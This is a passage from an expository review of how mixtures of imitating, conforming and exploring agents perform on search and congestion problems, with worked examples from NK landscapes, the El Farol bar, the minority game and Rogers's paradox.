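A mixed population may also never settle. *From Discrete to Continuous Mixed Populations of Conformists, Nonconformists, and Imitators* (Aghaeeyan and Ramazi, 2026) studies populations in which three types of agent choose between two options, with one agent at a time reconsidering its choice. Imitators copy the agent with the highest payoff. Conformists choose an option once enough others have, and nonconformists choose it only while few others have. Unlike agents that copy whatever is popular, these conformists know their own payoffs and join the crowd because doing so gives them a higher payoff.

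One example is a community in which people can enrol for a free flu shot, cancel and enrol again. Imitators make up 69% of the population, nonconformists 19% and conformists 12%. In a simulated group of 100 that starts with nobody enrolled, enrolment may rise and fall indefinitely around 28.6%. One type of nonconformist wants to enrol below that level and cancel above it. At the same level, the best-paid people earn the same whether they are enrolled or not, so a small change in enrolment can also reverse what the imitators do.

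The swings were smaller in groups of 200 and smaller still in groups of 400. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi proved that the swings in their model shrink to zero as the population grows. The proof requires that everyone mixes freely, that payoffs change linearly with popularity, and that some technical conditions rule out exact ties. It doesn't establish how large a population has to be for the swings to become negligible.

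The swings can occur without a mix of types. In *From Discrete to Continuous Highest-earning Imitation Dynamics*, Aghaeeyan and Ramazi (2026) found that small groups could also fluctuate forever when everyone copies the highest earners but people's payoffs differ. The fluctuations again vanished as the group grew.

A population can settle in this sense without settling on the best option. Because these agents never choose at random, a large population of them could settle and then be unable to respond if an abandoned option improved.

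## When a mixed group searches better than a uniform one

An agent with two or three options can try them all, but many problems have far too many possible solutions for that. A firm with 12 yes-or-no decisions can combine them in 2^12 = 4,096 ways, and with 48 decisions there are about 280 trillion combinations. Agents facing such problems have to search, either by making small changes to their current solution or by copying from others.

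The rules take a slightly different form in search problems. An agent that repeats the best keeps the best solution found so far and accepts only changes that improve it. An agent that chooses at random makes random changes, whatever their effect. Copiers can adopt the most common solution, but in most models they copy the agent with the highest payoff (payoff-based imitation). Payoffs usually don't depend on luck, so an agent learns exactly what a solution is worth as soon as it tries it. The hard part is therefore finding good solutions, rather than judging the options as in a bandit problem.

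### A landscape with several peaks

The usual test problem is the NK landscape, which Stuart Kauffman introduced as a model of how genes interact. A solution is a string of N digits, each 0 or 1. Every digit contributes something between 0 and 1 to the payoff, and its contribution depends on the digit itself and on K others. The payoff is the average of the N contributions:

payoff = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N.

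The model normally draws the contributions at random, but this small example uses fixed values. With N = 3 and K = 1, each digit's contribution depends on that digit and the one to its right, and the last digit's right-hand neighbour is the first digit. A digit contributes 0.6 if both are 0, 0.9 if both are 1, 0.3 if it is a 0 followed by a 1, and 0.2 if it is a 1 followed by a 0.

| Solution | Contributions (in some order) | Payoff |
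|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 001, 010 or 100 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.37 |
| 011, 101 or 110 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.47 |
| 111 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 |

The best solution is 111, but 000 is a local peak, because changing any one digit lowers the payoff from 0.60 to 0.37. An agent that tries changing one random digit per round and accepts only improvements can never leave 000. If it starts at random, it ends up there a quarter of the time.

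A higher K usually means more peaks. With K = 0, each digit has its own best setting, so there is only one peak. With K = N − 1, there are 2^N/(N + 1) peaks on average, or about 315 when N is 12. Fontanari (2015), in *Exploring NK Fitness Landscapes Using Imitative Learning*, counted 5 peaks on one landscape with N = 12 and K = 2, and 53 on another with K = 4. On the first landscape, the second-highest peak scored 98% as high as the highest but differed from it in three digits. A group that settles there loses little, but it cannot reach the highest peak through a series of small improvements.

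### Why it can pay to agree slowly

Suppose one agent is at 000 and another is at 011, one change away from 111. The first earns more, but if the second copies it, both are stuck at 0.60.

Smaldino, Moser and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, argue that many ways of improving a group's search work by preventing this kind of early agreement. Transient diversity, a term they take from Kevin Zollman, means that members hold different solutions for a while and then settle on one. The longer the variety lasts, the more solutions the group explores and the better its final choice tends to be. But the group also takes longer to settle, and if the variety never ends, the best solution never spreads.

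Several things can slow agreement down:

- **Inertia.** Agents adopt another's solution only if it is much better than their own. Boroomand and Smaldino (2023), in *Superiority Bias and Communication Noise Can Enhance Collective Problem Solving*, tested this on NK landscapes and found that it could improve the result.
- **Noise.** In the same model, a copier could fail to pick up a digit and keep its own instead. Groups found better solutions as the failure rate rose, up to the highest rate tested, 50%.
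- **Sparse contact.** In one experiment, people combined ingredients into a remedy for a virus, and each successful recipe became an ingredient for later ones. More than half of the partly connected groups got past the dead ends in the game, but no group did in which everyone saw everyone else's results.

Campbell, Izquierdo and Goldstone (2022), in *Partial copying and the role of diversity in social learning performance*, found that copying only part of a solution helps because it maintains variety, but that moderate variety is best. *Group problem solving* suggests dividing a community into semi-isolated groups as a compromise between keeping variety and spreading good solutions.

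The evidence from people is mixed. In a large experiment by Mason and Watts, fully connected groups did best even on problems with several peaks. Smaldino and colleagues reply that these people, unlike most simulated agents, kept trying different solutions even though they could see everyone else's. That is a fair defence, but it means a test of the principle has to measure the variety of solutions directly, because the number of connections isn't a reliable substitute.

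None of these mechanisms requires a mixed population, because all members can be equally stubborn, careless or isolated. Transient diversity is variety in the solutions that agents hold, and giving agents different rules is only one way to produce it.

### A direct test

Fontanari (2016), in *When more of the same is better*, tested whether different rules help. Each agent starts with a random string. In every round it does one of two things:

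1. With probability p, it copies. It picks one of the digits in which it differs from the best string in the group and changes that digit to match.
2. Otherwise, it explores by changing one random digit, and keeps the change even if the payoff falls. An agent whose string is identical to the best one always explores.

The search ends when any agent reaches the highest peak. The total effort is the number of agents multiplied by the number of rounds, so a group twice as large has to finish in half as many rounds to do equally well.

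Fontanari compared three kinds of group, all with an average p of 0.5. In the uniform group, every agent had p = 0.5. In one mixed group, p was spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the other, each agent had a p of 0, 0.5 or 1 with equal probability, so the group contained pure explorers and near-pure copiers. For the rugged problems, Fontanari ran 100,000 searches on each of at least 1,000 landscapes.

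With K = 0, the best group was one where every agent had p = 1, since copying the leader always moves an agent towards the only peak. On the rugged problem, with N = 12 and K = 3, the result depended on group size. Uniform groups of about 20 to 2,000 agents easily got trapped near local peaks and could take extremely long to escape. Mixed groups mostly avoided this, and at some sizes they needed less than a tenth of the work that uniform groups did. But a uniform group of about seven agents needed the least work of all.

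A short calculation shows why mixing helps a trapped group. Suppose everyone is on a local peak and a higher one is d digits away. An agent on the peak explores automatically, so its first step is free. After that, it must explore d − 1 more times in a row, because copying would pull it back. The probability of this is (1 − p)^(d−1), and the table gives its average over the group. (The agent must also pick the right digits, but the chance of that is the same in every group.)

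| Distance to the higher peak | All 0.5 | Spread evenly | Split among 0, 0.5 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 digits | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 5 digits | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

A few agents that hardly ever copy raise this average far more than a few that always copy lower it. The advantage grows with the distance to the higher peak. Consistent with this, the agents that copied least were the most likely to find the answer at the sizes where groups tended to get trapped.

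A small group needs such agents less. An agent on a peak has to leave it on its next turn, and if few others are there, the group soon loses the peak and moves on. In a large group, enough copies of the best string remain to keep pulling the others back. Fontanari also points out that the best size for a uniform group is close to N. The agents then cluster around the best string, each usually differing from it in one or two digits. Only N strings are one change away, so agents in a much larger group would repeat one another's work. At the best size, the frequent copiers had their highest chance of finding the answer, which suggests that dedicated explorers added little there.

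With N = 18 and K = 5, mixed groups did best with fewer than ten agents, but the uniform group did much better with 10 to 30 and again had the lowest cost overall.

This considerably weakens the general claim. Mixing protects a group whose size is badly chosen, but a uniform group is better if someone can choose the size. Even when mixing prevented the trap on the smaller problem, the mixed groups did only slightly better than agents who never communicated. Fontanari adds that giving each agent fewer contacts is a more efficient way out of the trap than mixing.

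### Copying the popular on a rugged problem

Fontanari's agents copy the most successful member, so the experiment doesn't test copying the popular. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) compared the two kinds of copying in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, using NK landscapes with N = 15. Each of 100 agents looked at a few others and considered either the best solution among them or the most common one. It adopted that solution only if it scored higher than its own. Otherwise it tried changing one digit of its own solution and kept the change if the score improved.

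With K = 0, every group found the peak, and those that copied the best got there fastest. With K = 7, copying the best again gave the highest payoffs early on, but soon everyone held the same mediocre solution. Over 200 rounds, agents that looked at three others and considered the most common solution did best by a large margin. If all three held different solutions, the agent searched for itself, so a solution spread only after several agents had reached it.

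Looking at nine others gave worse results because the larger samples made it easier to find something to copy early on. Imitate-the-popular can therefore be the better way to copy on a hard problem if agents check the payoff and see few others. But all agents in a group in this study used the same combination of copying and searching, and Barkoczi and Galesic left mixtures of rules to future work.

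### The mix or the average

A mixed group may beat a uniform one only because the uniform group has the wrong setting. In the 2015 study, Fontanari varied p in uniform groups and found that for any group size some value did at least as well as independent search, and that the best value fell as the group grew. The large uniform groups that got trapped at p = 0.5 might therefore have escaped by copying less, without any mixing.

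Sulik, Bahrami and Deroy, in *Tolerance for failure unleashes the benefits of cognitive diversity*, simulated mixed and uniform groups of 40 scientists exploring a map with two hills of valuable findings. In the mixed groups, some scientists were much readier than others to follow a successful colleague, but the average readiness was the same as in the uniform groups. Both kinds of group performed about equally well.

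In that version, scientists reconsidered their direction as soon as they went downhill. When Sulik and colleagues let them tolerate some decline, mixed groups made up mostly of ready followers did much better on bumpy maps, while uniform groups hardly changed. On smooth maps, the same tolerance made mixed groups worse. Independent explorers may need to cross poor ground before they find anything, so a group gains little from them if they turn back as soon as they start going downhill.

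Other studies are more favourable to mixing. *Collaboration in Social Problem-Solving* (Noble, Prates and colleagues, 2015) separated agents' exploring from their exploiting and found that diverse populations outperformed homogeneous ones, whether the network spread information quickly or slowly. Diversity among agents also mattered more than whether they changed their behaviour strategically. The advantage of diverse populations is compatible with Fontanari's result, in which mixed groups also won at many sizes. *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019) found that the placement of agents matters too, with groups doing better when each cluster of the network contained agents with different search abilities.

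A uniform group can also get the benefit by changing how it copies. In simulations of 100 agents with N = 20, agents in one community always copied their best neighbour, while those in another copied a random neighbour from among those doing better than they were. The second community usually ended with higher payoffs, though it took longer to agree. The advantage was less reliable when agents copied in every round, which left them little time to explore around each solution. A community in which 40% of agents used the second rule beat the one that always copied the best, but only because it contained some agents with the better rule. It did worse than the community in which everyone used that rule.

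A mixed group's average can rise even when its members don't help one another. In *From Individual to Social Imitation* (2026), Almirall and Tucci simulated firms that could adopt practices common among successful firms. Adopting these practices without checking them was no better than copying a single competitor, but firms that first checked how a practice fitted their own set-up did better. When only a minority could check, the population's average still rose, but the whole gain went to that minority.

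### When the landscape changes

Variety may not protect a group when the problem itself changes. In *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow*, Almirall and Tucci (2026) simulated 100 firms making 48 interdependent decisions over 400 rounds, and changed some or all of the payoffs at round 200. On average, the change improved the best solution that industries of similar firms eventually found, because these firms had run out of improvements and the change gave them new ones to look for. It hurt diverse industries, which lost a stock of useful shared practices.

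Even so, diverse industries ended up ahead in every case. A diverse industry that went through a complete change of payoffs still finished ahead of a uniform one that went through none. Variety helped mainly by producing better solutions all along, and less by cushioning the change. After a complete change, fewer than one in twelve shared practices lost support among leading firms, so popularity was a poor guide to which practices still worked.

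### What a group of foragers gains and loses

A search can be judged by more than the best solution it finds. *Social learning moderates the tradeoffs between efficiency, stability, and equity* (Li, Rahimian and Fang, 2025) simulates 50 foragers looking for 6,000 food items scattered in patches across a square. A forager that finds food searches nearby and attracts others within a certain range. All foragers follow the same rule, so any mix of exploring and exploiting comes from each forager switching between the two.

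With no sharing, foragers spent about 90% of their time looking for new patches and rarely helped one another collect the food in a patch. With ten patches, the group collected food fastest and most steadily when signals reached about 15% of the width of the square. When signals reached 70% of the width, nearly everyone rushed to the same patch and emptied it. Late arrivals had given up their own search and got very little, and the group then went without food until somebody found another patch.

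The wide range made the foragers' shares more equal, because they all fed at the same places. A group therefore can't have both the fastest collection and the most equal shares, although faster collection was also steadier. The best range was larger when the food lay in fewer patches. It was also larger when the square contained hazards, because a larger range let foragers warn others farther away.

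### Ruggedness, group size and deadline

A mix is most useful on a problem with many peaks, but a group rarely knows in advance how many there are. It can get an idea from small changes. On an NK landscape, the correlation between the payoffs of two solutions that differ in one digit is

1 − (K + 1)/N.

With N = 12, the correlation between payoffs before and after a single change is 0.92 for K = 0 and 0.67 for K = 3. If single changes often alter the payoff a lot, the problem is probably rugged and copying the leader is risky. If they hardly alter it, a uniform group of agents that copy readily should do well.

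The value of mixing also depends on whether anyone can adjust the group. In Fontanari's model, a uniform group of roughly N agents is better than a mixed one, and a larger uniform group can copy less. The argument for mixing is strongest when a group is much larger than N and nobody can change its size, contacts or copying rate.

Even on a rugged problem, the deadline can determine whether copying or searching is better. In the three-digit example, suppose an agent at 001 can copy a colleague at 000 or search on its own, keeping only improvements. Copying gives it 0.60 in every round. Searching gives it an expected 0.51 in the first round, 0.61 in the second, 0.67 in the third and 0.71 in the fourth. If only the final payoff counts, searching is better when there are at least two rounds. If the payoffs from every round are added up, searching is better when there are at least four. With more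 time, the expected payoff from searching approaches 0.80 per round, and once the agent has found 111, its colleague can copy that solution.

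## When agents compete for the same option

In the examples so far, an option is equally good whether one agent uses it or a hundred do. Roads, fishing grounds and computer servers are different, because each extra user leaves less for the others. Under such congestion, copying the popular does harm even when the popular option is good, and a rule that would help a single agent can fail if everyone follows it.

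### Two servers

Suppose 100 agents each send one job per round to one of two servers. Each server can process 50 jobs a round, so an even split serves everyone. If the agents see that the last round's loads were 60 and 40 and all choose the emptier server, it gets 100 jobs and the other gets none. In the next round they all switch to the other server. Half the jobs fail every round, although any agent that switched alone would have been served.

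Now suppose 40 of the agents keep using the server that has worked best for them and have settled with 20 on each. Another 40 choose at random, which puts 20 on each server, give or take 3. Only the last 20 switch to whichever server was emptier in the previous round. The loads are then about 60 and 40, and the busier server changes every round. About 10 jobs fail instead of 50.

If copiers of the popular replace the 20 switchers, the loads are again about 60 and 40, but the same server is crowded every time because the copiers choose whichever server was more crowded in the previous round. Chance would make the other server the more crowded one only about once in 3,000 rounds. If failed jobs wait in a queue, the ten left over from one round with switchers can be handled in the next, when that server's load falls to 40. With copiers, the queue grows by ten jobs a round while the other server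 has spare capacity.

| Population | Loads | Jobs that fail per round |
|---|---|---|
| 100 switchers | 100 and 0, alternating | 50 |
| 100 copiers | 100 and 0, always the same way round | 50 |
| 40 repeaters, 40 random, 20 switchers | about 60 and 40, alternating | 10 |
| 40 repeaters, 40 random, 20 copiers | about 60 and 40, the same way round | 10 |
| 100 random choosers | 50 and 50, give or take 5 | 4 |
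| 100 repeaters, evenly settled | 50 and 50 | 0 |

If ten repeaters switched from the crowded server to the other one, each server would again have 50 jobs. But as soon as the other server happened to have more jobs, all the copiers would move to it, and it would then have 70.

If c agents act alike and the rest split evenly, the busier server gets 50 + c/2 jobs. The mix helps only by keeping c small. Both uniform populations at the bottom of the table do better than the mix.

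### The El Farol bar

*Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) made this problem famous with an example based on El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Each week, 100 people decide whether to go. They can't consult one another, and they know only how many people came in past weeks. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 turn up.

No definite forecast of attendance can be right if everyone shares it and acts on it. All 100 agents go if the forecast is below 60, and none go if it is above 60. A better forecasting method doesn't help, because the forecast changes the attendance it is meant to predict.

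Arthur therefore gave his simulated agents different forecasting rules. He wrote several dozen simple ones, such as "the same as last week", "the average of the last four weeks", "the same as five weeks ago" and "67". After one sample run of attendances ending in 35, these four rules predict 35, 49, 76 and 67. Each agent received a random handful of rules, tracked their accuracy and acted on the most accurate one, which is repeat-the-best applied to forecasts.

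Average attendance always converged to 60. At any time, about 40% of the forecasts in use were above 60 and 60% were below, although individual agents kept changing which forecast they used. Arthur explains that if 70% of the forecasts were above 60 for a while, only about 30 people would come, so more agents would switch to rules that predicted about 30, and attendance would rise again. Regular cycles also disappeared, because agents who noticed that every third week was crowded would stay at home that week.

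The result depends on agents having varied rules. If every rule predicted fewer than 60, all 100 agents would go every week. Arthur leaves readers to consider what would happen if all agents held the same set of rules. They would rank the rules identically and, barring ties, all use the same one, so attendance would be either 0 or 100.

An average attendance of 60 is weak evidence that the agents share the bar well, because attendance that alternated between 20 and 100 would have the same average. The agents all follow one rule, "use your most accurate forecast", and differ only in the forecasts they can choose from. Arthur doubted that more intelligent forecasting would change the outcome much. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) reports that language models sharing a limited resource coordinated no better than simple baselines.

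### The minority game

In 1997 Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang simplified the bar problem into a game that Moro describes in detail in *The Minority Game*. An odd number of agents, N, each choose one of two sides, and those on the smaller side win. Unlike in the case of the two servers, there are always more losers than winners.

The agents know only which side won in each of the last m rounds. Before the game, each agent draws a few strategies at random, usually two. A strategy is a table that gives a choice for each of the 2^m possible histories. With m = 3 there are 8 histories and so 2^8 = 256 possible tables. After every round, an agent gives a point to each of its tables that would have picked the winning side, whether or not it used that table. In the next round it uses the table with the most points.

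The usual measure of waste depends on A, the number of agents on one side minus the number on the other:

waste = σ²/N, where σ² is the variance of A.

An agent who tosses a coin adds either +1 or −1 to A, which has a variance of 1. The variances of N independent coin tosses add up to N, so random choice has a waste of 1. The best possible value is 1/N, when the sides differ by a single agent every time. With 101 agents, a waste of 1 means that a typical split is about 45 to 56, and a waste of 9 means about 35 to 66. (Some studies count the agents on one side instead of taking the difference. As *Crowd-Anticrowd Theory of Multi-Agent Minority Games* explains, this divides the variance by four, so random choice then scores 0.25.)

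For a given number of tables per agent, waste depends on the ratio of possible histories to agents, 2^m/N. These are the three regimes for 101 agents with two tables each:

| Memory, m | 2^m/N | Waste |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | well above 1, worse than random |
| 5 | 0.32 | near its minimum, better than random |
| 10 | 10.1 | close to 1, about the same as random |

When the ratio is small, there are few different tables for so many agents, so many of them hold the table that currently has the most points and make the same choice. *Minority Games With Applications to Distributed Decision Making and Control* (2016) describes this as a herding effect. When the ratio is very large, the agents' tables are so weakly related that their choices look like coin tosses. In between, the agents partly coordinate, although each cares only about winning. *Minority Games* (2008) puts the minimum at a ratio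 of about 0.3374.

More memory therefore helps only up to a point, and the best amount depends on the size of the population. Agents with m = 5 do well in a group of 101 but do worse than coin tossers in a group of 1,001, where the ratio falls to 0.03.

### Changing the mix

Many studies have tried to reduce waste in the crowded regime by making agents differ. The simplest remedy is to add some randomness. In *Mixed population Minority Game with generalized strategies*, Jefferies, Hart and colleagues let a fraction q of 101 agents play the worse of their two tables with probability θ, while the rest always played the better one. They derived the formula

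σ = (1 − 2qθ) × σ₀,

where σ₀ is the standard deviation when everyone plays the better table. At θ = ½, the first group in effect tosses a coin between its tables. If σ₀ is twice the value for random choice, half of the population has to do this just to match random choice. With a smaller fraction, no value of θ is enough.

However, the best population here is again a uniform one. In the formula, waste keeps falling as q rises to 1, and in the simulations a population made up entirely of partly random agents could beat coin tossing. The formula does underestimate waste once it falls below the random level.

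The case for variety is stronger when agents differ in memory length. In *Enhanced winnings in a mixed-ability population playing a minority game*, Johnson, Hui and colleagues combined agents with memories of 3 and 6 in a population of 101, with seven tables each. A population of either kind alone was in the crowded regime. A mix of about 35 short-memory and 65 long-memory agents had the highest average winnings, above those of either uniform population.

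Part of the gain comes from splitting one crowd in two. If 100 agents always move together, the variance is proportional to 100², or 10,000. If two groups of 50 move independently, it is proportional to 2 × 50², or 5,000. The mixed population did better than this calculation predicts because the long-memory agents could also exploit patterns that the short-memory agents left in the results. With more than about 45 short-memory agents present, the average long-memory agent won over half the time, which the average agent in a uniform population can never do. However, the peak in average winnings vanished when agents had only two tables each, or when the experimenters fed them a random history.

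Agents can also differ only in the starting scores of their tables. Wong, Lim and Gao (2004), in *Multi-agent Cooperation in Diverse Population Games*, added random biases to these scores. Agents who hold the same two tables would otherwise always switch between them at the same moment, but with biases each switches when the difference in points passes its own threshold, so only a few change sides at once. Their longer account, *Effects of Diversity on Multi-agent Systems*, reports that waste fell roughly in inverse proportion to the diversity of the biases over a wide range. The biases made no difference outside the crowded regime.

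The mix with the least waste can also be risky, because a small change in its composition can raise waste sharply. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Reinforcement Learning Synergy in Resource Allocation*, combined the usual table-using agents with agents that use Q-learning, a method that keeps a separate estimate of each side's value after each history. In a population of 301 with a memory of 3, Q-learners alone did better than random choice. Replacing some of them with table users lowered waste further, because the two groups' swings partly cancelled out. Waste was lowest when table users made up about 73% of the population, but it jumped just above that share. Near this threshold, some runs ended with low waste and others with high waste.

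The benefits in this mix were also uneven. Some Q-learners learned to choose whichever side had been winning recently, which kept either side from being underused for long. These agents helped the whole population but earned less than the other Q-learners.

A population may produce a mix without anyone designing it. In *Self-Organized Segregation within an Evolving Population* (1999), Johnson, Hui and colleagues gave all agents the same record of which side had won after each pattern of recent results. Each agent followed the record with probability p and otherwise bet against it. An agent that lost too often moved to a new p near its old one. Most agents ended up close to p = 0 or p = 1, almost always betting against the record or almost always following it. Their choices were more evenly divided than coin tosses would have been, and agents near p = ½ did worst.

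### When everyone wants the same thing

In the minority game, agents gain by being different, so it is no surprise that variety helps. Matzke and Challet, in *Emergence of heterogeneity in a noncompetitive resource allocation problem*, studied a case where identical behaviour would be perfect in principle. A group of bathers share a limited supply of hot water. If cold water has a temperature of 0 and hot water 1, everyone wants 0.5. When N bathers all set their taps to the same fraction of hot water, φ, and together ask for more than the supply, each gets

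temperature = 1 / (1 + N(1 − φ)).

With 20 bathers, the ideal setting is 95% hot. A setting of 90% gives 0.33 and 100% gives 1, so if the taps move only in steps of ten percentage points, the bathers can't get close to 0.5 by all choosing the same setting. The more bathers there are, the more finely they need to adjust their taps.

Matzke and Challet compared bathers whose taps all had the same positions with bathers whose taps had random positions. Averaged over taps with different numbers of positions, the varied group's mean temperature missed the target of 0.5 by 0.019, compared with 0.043 for the identical group. But individual bathers in the varied group were further from the target on average, because some got water that was much too hot or too cold.

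Matzke and Challet conclude that a population of identical bathers is evolutionarily unstable, meaning that bathers with different settings could establish themselves in it. Their evidence is somewhat mixed. When they put one bather with random settings among 19 identical ones, it usually did at least as well as the others for only about a quarter of the numbers of tap positions they tried. When every bather could choose between standard and random positions, and could judge well what each would have given, neither kind took over, and about 42% of bathers used a standard one.

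### Why not just toss coins?

Identical agents can make different choices if each one chooses at random. In the two-server example, 100 agents who each toss their own coin lose only about four jobs per round. None of them can expect to do better by choosing differently, because both servers are equally busy on average. Game theorists call this a mixed equilibrium, where "mixed" refers to each agent's random choice, not to a population whose agents follow different rules.

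This is a serious objection to the case for mixed populations, and it gets stronger as the population grows. The number of failed jobs grows only with the square root of N, so 10,000 agents sharing two servers of capacity 5,000 would lose about 0.4% of their jobs instead of 4%. The bar has a similar solution. Arthur noted that forecasting above 60 with probability 0.4 is an equilibrium, and 100 identical agents who each went with probability 0.6 would also produce an average attendance of 60. Zambrano (2004) calculated the mixed equilibria of the bar game and used them to analyse the pattern of attendance in Arthur's simulation.

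For this to work, the agents' random choices have to be independent. A hundred programs that started from the same random seed would all pick the same server. The agents also need to choose each server with the right probability. If the servers' capacities changed to 70 and 30, agents flipping fair coins would leave about 20 jobs unserved each round until they learned to pick the larger server about 70% of the time. If they all learned from the last round's loads and reacted too strongly, they would swing back and forth between the servers again. Even at equilibrium, an agent has no reason to keep randomising, because both servers are equally good for it.

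Some waste remains even when every agent tosses a fair coin. Suppose three agents play the minority game, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss. If all three toss coins, they all land on the same side a quarter of the time, and each loses half a point per round on average. If instead one always follows the shared record, one always bets against it and the third tosses a coin, there is always exactly one winner. The average loss per agent then falls to a third of a point per round, the smallest possible, but the coin tosser loses every round because it always joins one of the other two.

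But agents don't need different rules to split up. If they are numbered, one shared rule can send the odd-numbered agents to the first server and the even-numbered ones to the second. Marsili, Challet and Zecchina, in *Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem*, point out that two agents who can talk could agree to toss one coin and take opposite sides. Fifty such pairs would always split 50 to 50.

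Agents who know the loads can balance them without communicating by choosing at random whether to move. When the loads are 60 and 40, each agent on the busier server could move with probability 1/6. About ten would move, give or take 3, and the next round would be close to even. The agents then repeat this with the remaining imbalance and stop once the loads are equal. A population in which every agent follows this rule eventually loses no jobs, so it does better than both the original mix and plain coin tossing.

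Another remedy corrects a mistake in how agents judge the options they didn't choose. An agent on the losing side sees that the other side won, but doesn't account for the crowding it would have added by joining. Marsili and colleagues showed that giving a small bonus to the strategy an agent is already using reduces waste. With many agents, even a tiny bonus reduces waste substantially. All agents can apply the same correction, although in the model they still hold different strategies.

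Randomising is harder when only some agents do it and they don't know how many others do. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) analyses a large minority game in which ordinary agents lean slightly towards one side and better-informed agents try to pick the other. Suppose ordinary agents choose the first side 60% of the time and informed agents choose the second 80% of the time. The informed agents win if they make up less than a quarter of the population. Above that share, the second side becomes the majority and they lose.

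They can avoid this by replacing some of their choices with private coin tosses, but the rate has to rise with their share, f. In this example it must be above

1 − (1 − f) / (3f).

To avoid a loss, informed agents have to toss a coin in 67% of their choices when half the population is informed, and in 96% when nine-tenths is. Any fixed rate of coin tosses only raises the informed share of the population at which they start to lose. Tossing a coin in half of their choices, for instance, raises it from a quarter to 40%. When nearly everyone is informed, the most the informed agents can earn is close to zero, but they still do better than the ordinary agents, who lose 0.2 points per round on average.

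## Why the mix tends to break down, and what keeps it in place

Fixed explorers get lower payoffs than the agents around them. In the group of 100 with five explorers, the others were ahead by about 0.08 per round over the whole game, even counting the bad rounds just after the swap. An explorer that switched to copying like everyone else would gain most of that difference, because four explorers would remain to bring B back. The next explorer has nearly the same reason to switch. If all five do, the group loses B for good and its average payoff drops from 0.64 to 0.54.

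This can happen without any agent working it out. It is enough for agents with low payoffs to change their rule, or for evolution or a designer to keep the rules with the highest payoffs.

### Free-riding on exploration

An agent that explores gives up reward to gain information that everyone else can use. Economists call this a free-rider problem. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* (Morishita and Suzuki, 2026) reviews theoretical work on bandits with several players. In that work, when nobody can keep their findings private, rational agents leave exploring to others, so the group explores less than would be best for it.

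The evidence from people is mixed. In some of the experiments that Morishita and Suzuki review, people explored less in groups than alone, although the groups did better overall. In another, people who saw others exploring a lot explored more themselves. *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* notes that several research groups have found people copying less than would maximise their payoffs. People may therefore free-ride less than the theory predicts.

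Other agents can also stop learning from explorers. When Morishita and Suzuki let participants choose whom to learn from, most preferred partners who made fewer random choices. Participants with this preference mainly copied actions, while those who preferred more exploratory partners relied more on seeing others' rewards. If this holds more widely, agents that copy choices without seeing payoffs will tend to ignore the agents that produce new information.

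### Rogers's paradox

The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed in 1988 that copying can spread through a population without making it any better off. A simple version of the model has two types of agent. Learners always find the current best choice, which is worth 10, but lose 3 in finding it, so they net 7. Copiers lose nothing and do whatever a randomly chosen agent did in the previous round. In each round, the environment has a 10% chance of changing, which makes every earlier choice worthless.

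Let L be the fraction of learners and c the long-run chance that a copier's choice is current. A copier succeeds if the environment hasn't just changed and the agent it copied was up to date, so

c = 0.9 × [L + (1 − L) × c], which gives c = 0.9L / (0.1 + 0.9L).

| Learners | Copier's chance of a current choice | Copier earns | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| nearly 100% | 90% | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| 50% | 82% | 8.2 | 7.6 |
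| 26% | 70% | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 10% | 47% | 4.7 | 5.0 |

The first few copiers do very well. As they spread, they more often copy one another and use outdated choices. If agents keep moving to whichever rule earns more, the population settles at 26% learners, where both types earn 7, the same as everyone would have earned if nobody had ever copied.

Other numbers change the mix but not this result. If the environment changes in only 1% of rounds, the fraction of learners falls to 2.4%, and everyone still earns 7. A stable environment therefore supports very few learners. A group of 100 would have only two or three, who could easily disappear by chance.

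In Rogers's model, exploration shrinks but doesn't vanish, because changes hurt copiers often enough to keep learning worthwhile. In the running example, nothing changes for 50 rounds, so agents that switch rules quickly could all stop exploring before a change makes it useful again.

The economist John Conlisk described a similar balance in 1980, in *Costly Optimizers versus Cheap Imitators*. Optimisers pay to find the best action in a changing environment, while imitators follow others cheaply but less accurately. Both types can persist under competition, because imitators do worse when there are fewer optimisers to follow. Likewise, in the example above, a learner who is always right earns no more than a copier who is wrong 30% of the time.

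A mix can disappear even when both types earn the same payoff. Jost and Li (2013), in *Group level effects of social versus individual learning*, simulated buyers and sellers bargaining over a sum of 50. When one side contained both learners and imitators and the other only learners, the mixed side did better. Mixed sellers, for example, settled on a price of about 27 instead of the even split of 25. But the fraction of imitators varied between 22% and 88%, and after about 170 generations no learners were left. By then both types were earning the same, so chance alone could eliminate the learners. With a different copying rule, learners stayed in the majority.

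### Copying that checks

Rogers's copiers never notice that a choice is outdated. In 2007, Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda proposed a remedy they called critical social learning, in which an agent copies first and learns for itself only if the copied choice turns out badly.

Suppose everyone in the example does this. Every choice from the previous round was up to date, so copying fails only when the environment has just changed, which is 10% of the time. Learning lowers each agent's average earnings by 0.3, to 9.7. An agent that copied without checking would average only 9, so pure copiers can't spread.

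This assumes that checking doesn't reduce a learner's payoff. If it lowers the payoff by k in every round, critical learners get 9.7 − k, and pure copiers do better once k is above 0.7. The remedy should therefore work best where results come quickly and are easy to judge.

In the early 2000s, Kameda and Nakanishi tested a related idea with people in a changing environment, who could pay to search for themselves or look at what others had chosen. Groups that could do both did better than groups that could only search. Rogers's result depends on agents that always learn or always copy, whereas people can switch to whichever works better at the time.

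Being selective about whom to copy can also help. *Payoff selectivity drives collective intelligence during dynamic resource tracking in humans* identifies copying based on payoff as the main reason some groups did well at finding and following a resource in a three-dimensional environment, and reports that grouping people together wasn't enough by itself.

These remedies work without a mixed population. In the critical-learning example, all agents follow the same rule, and each explores only when it has a reason to.

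### The social learning strategies tournament

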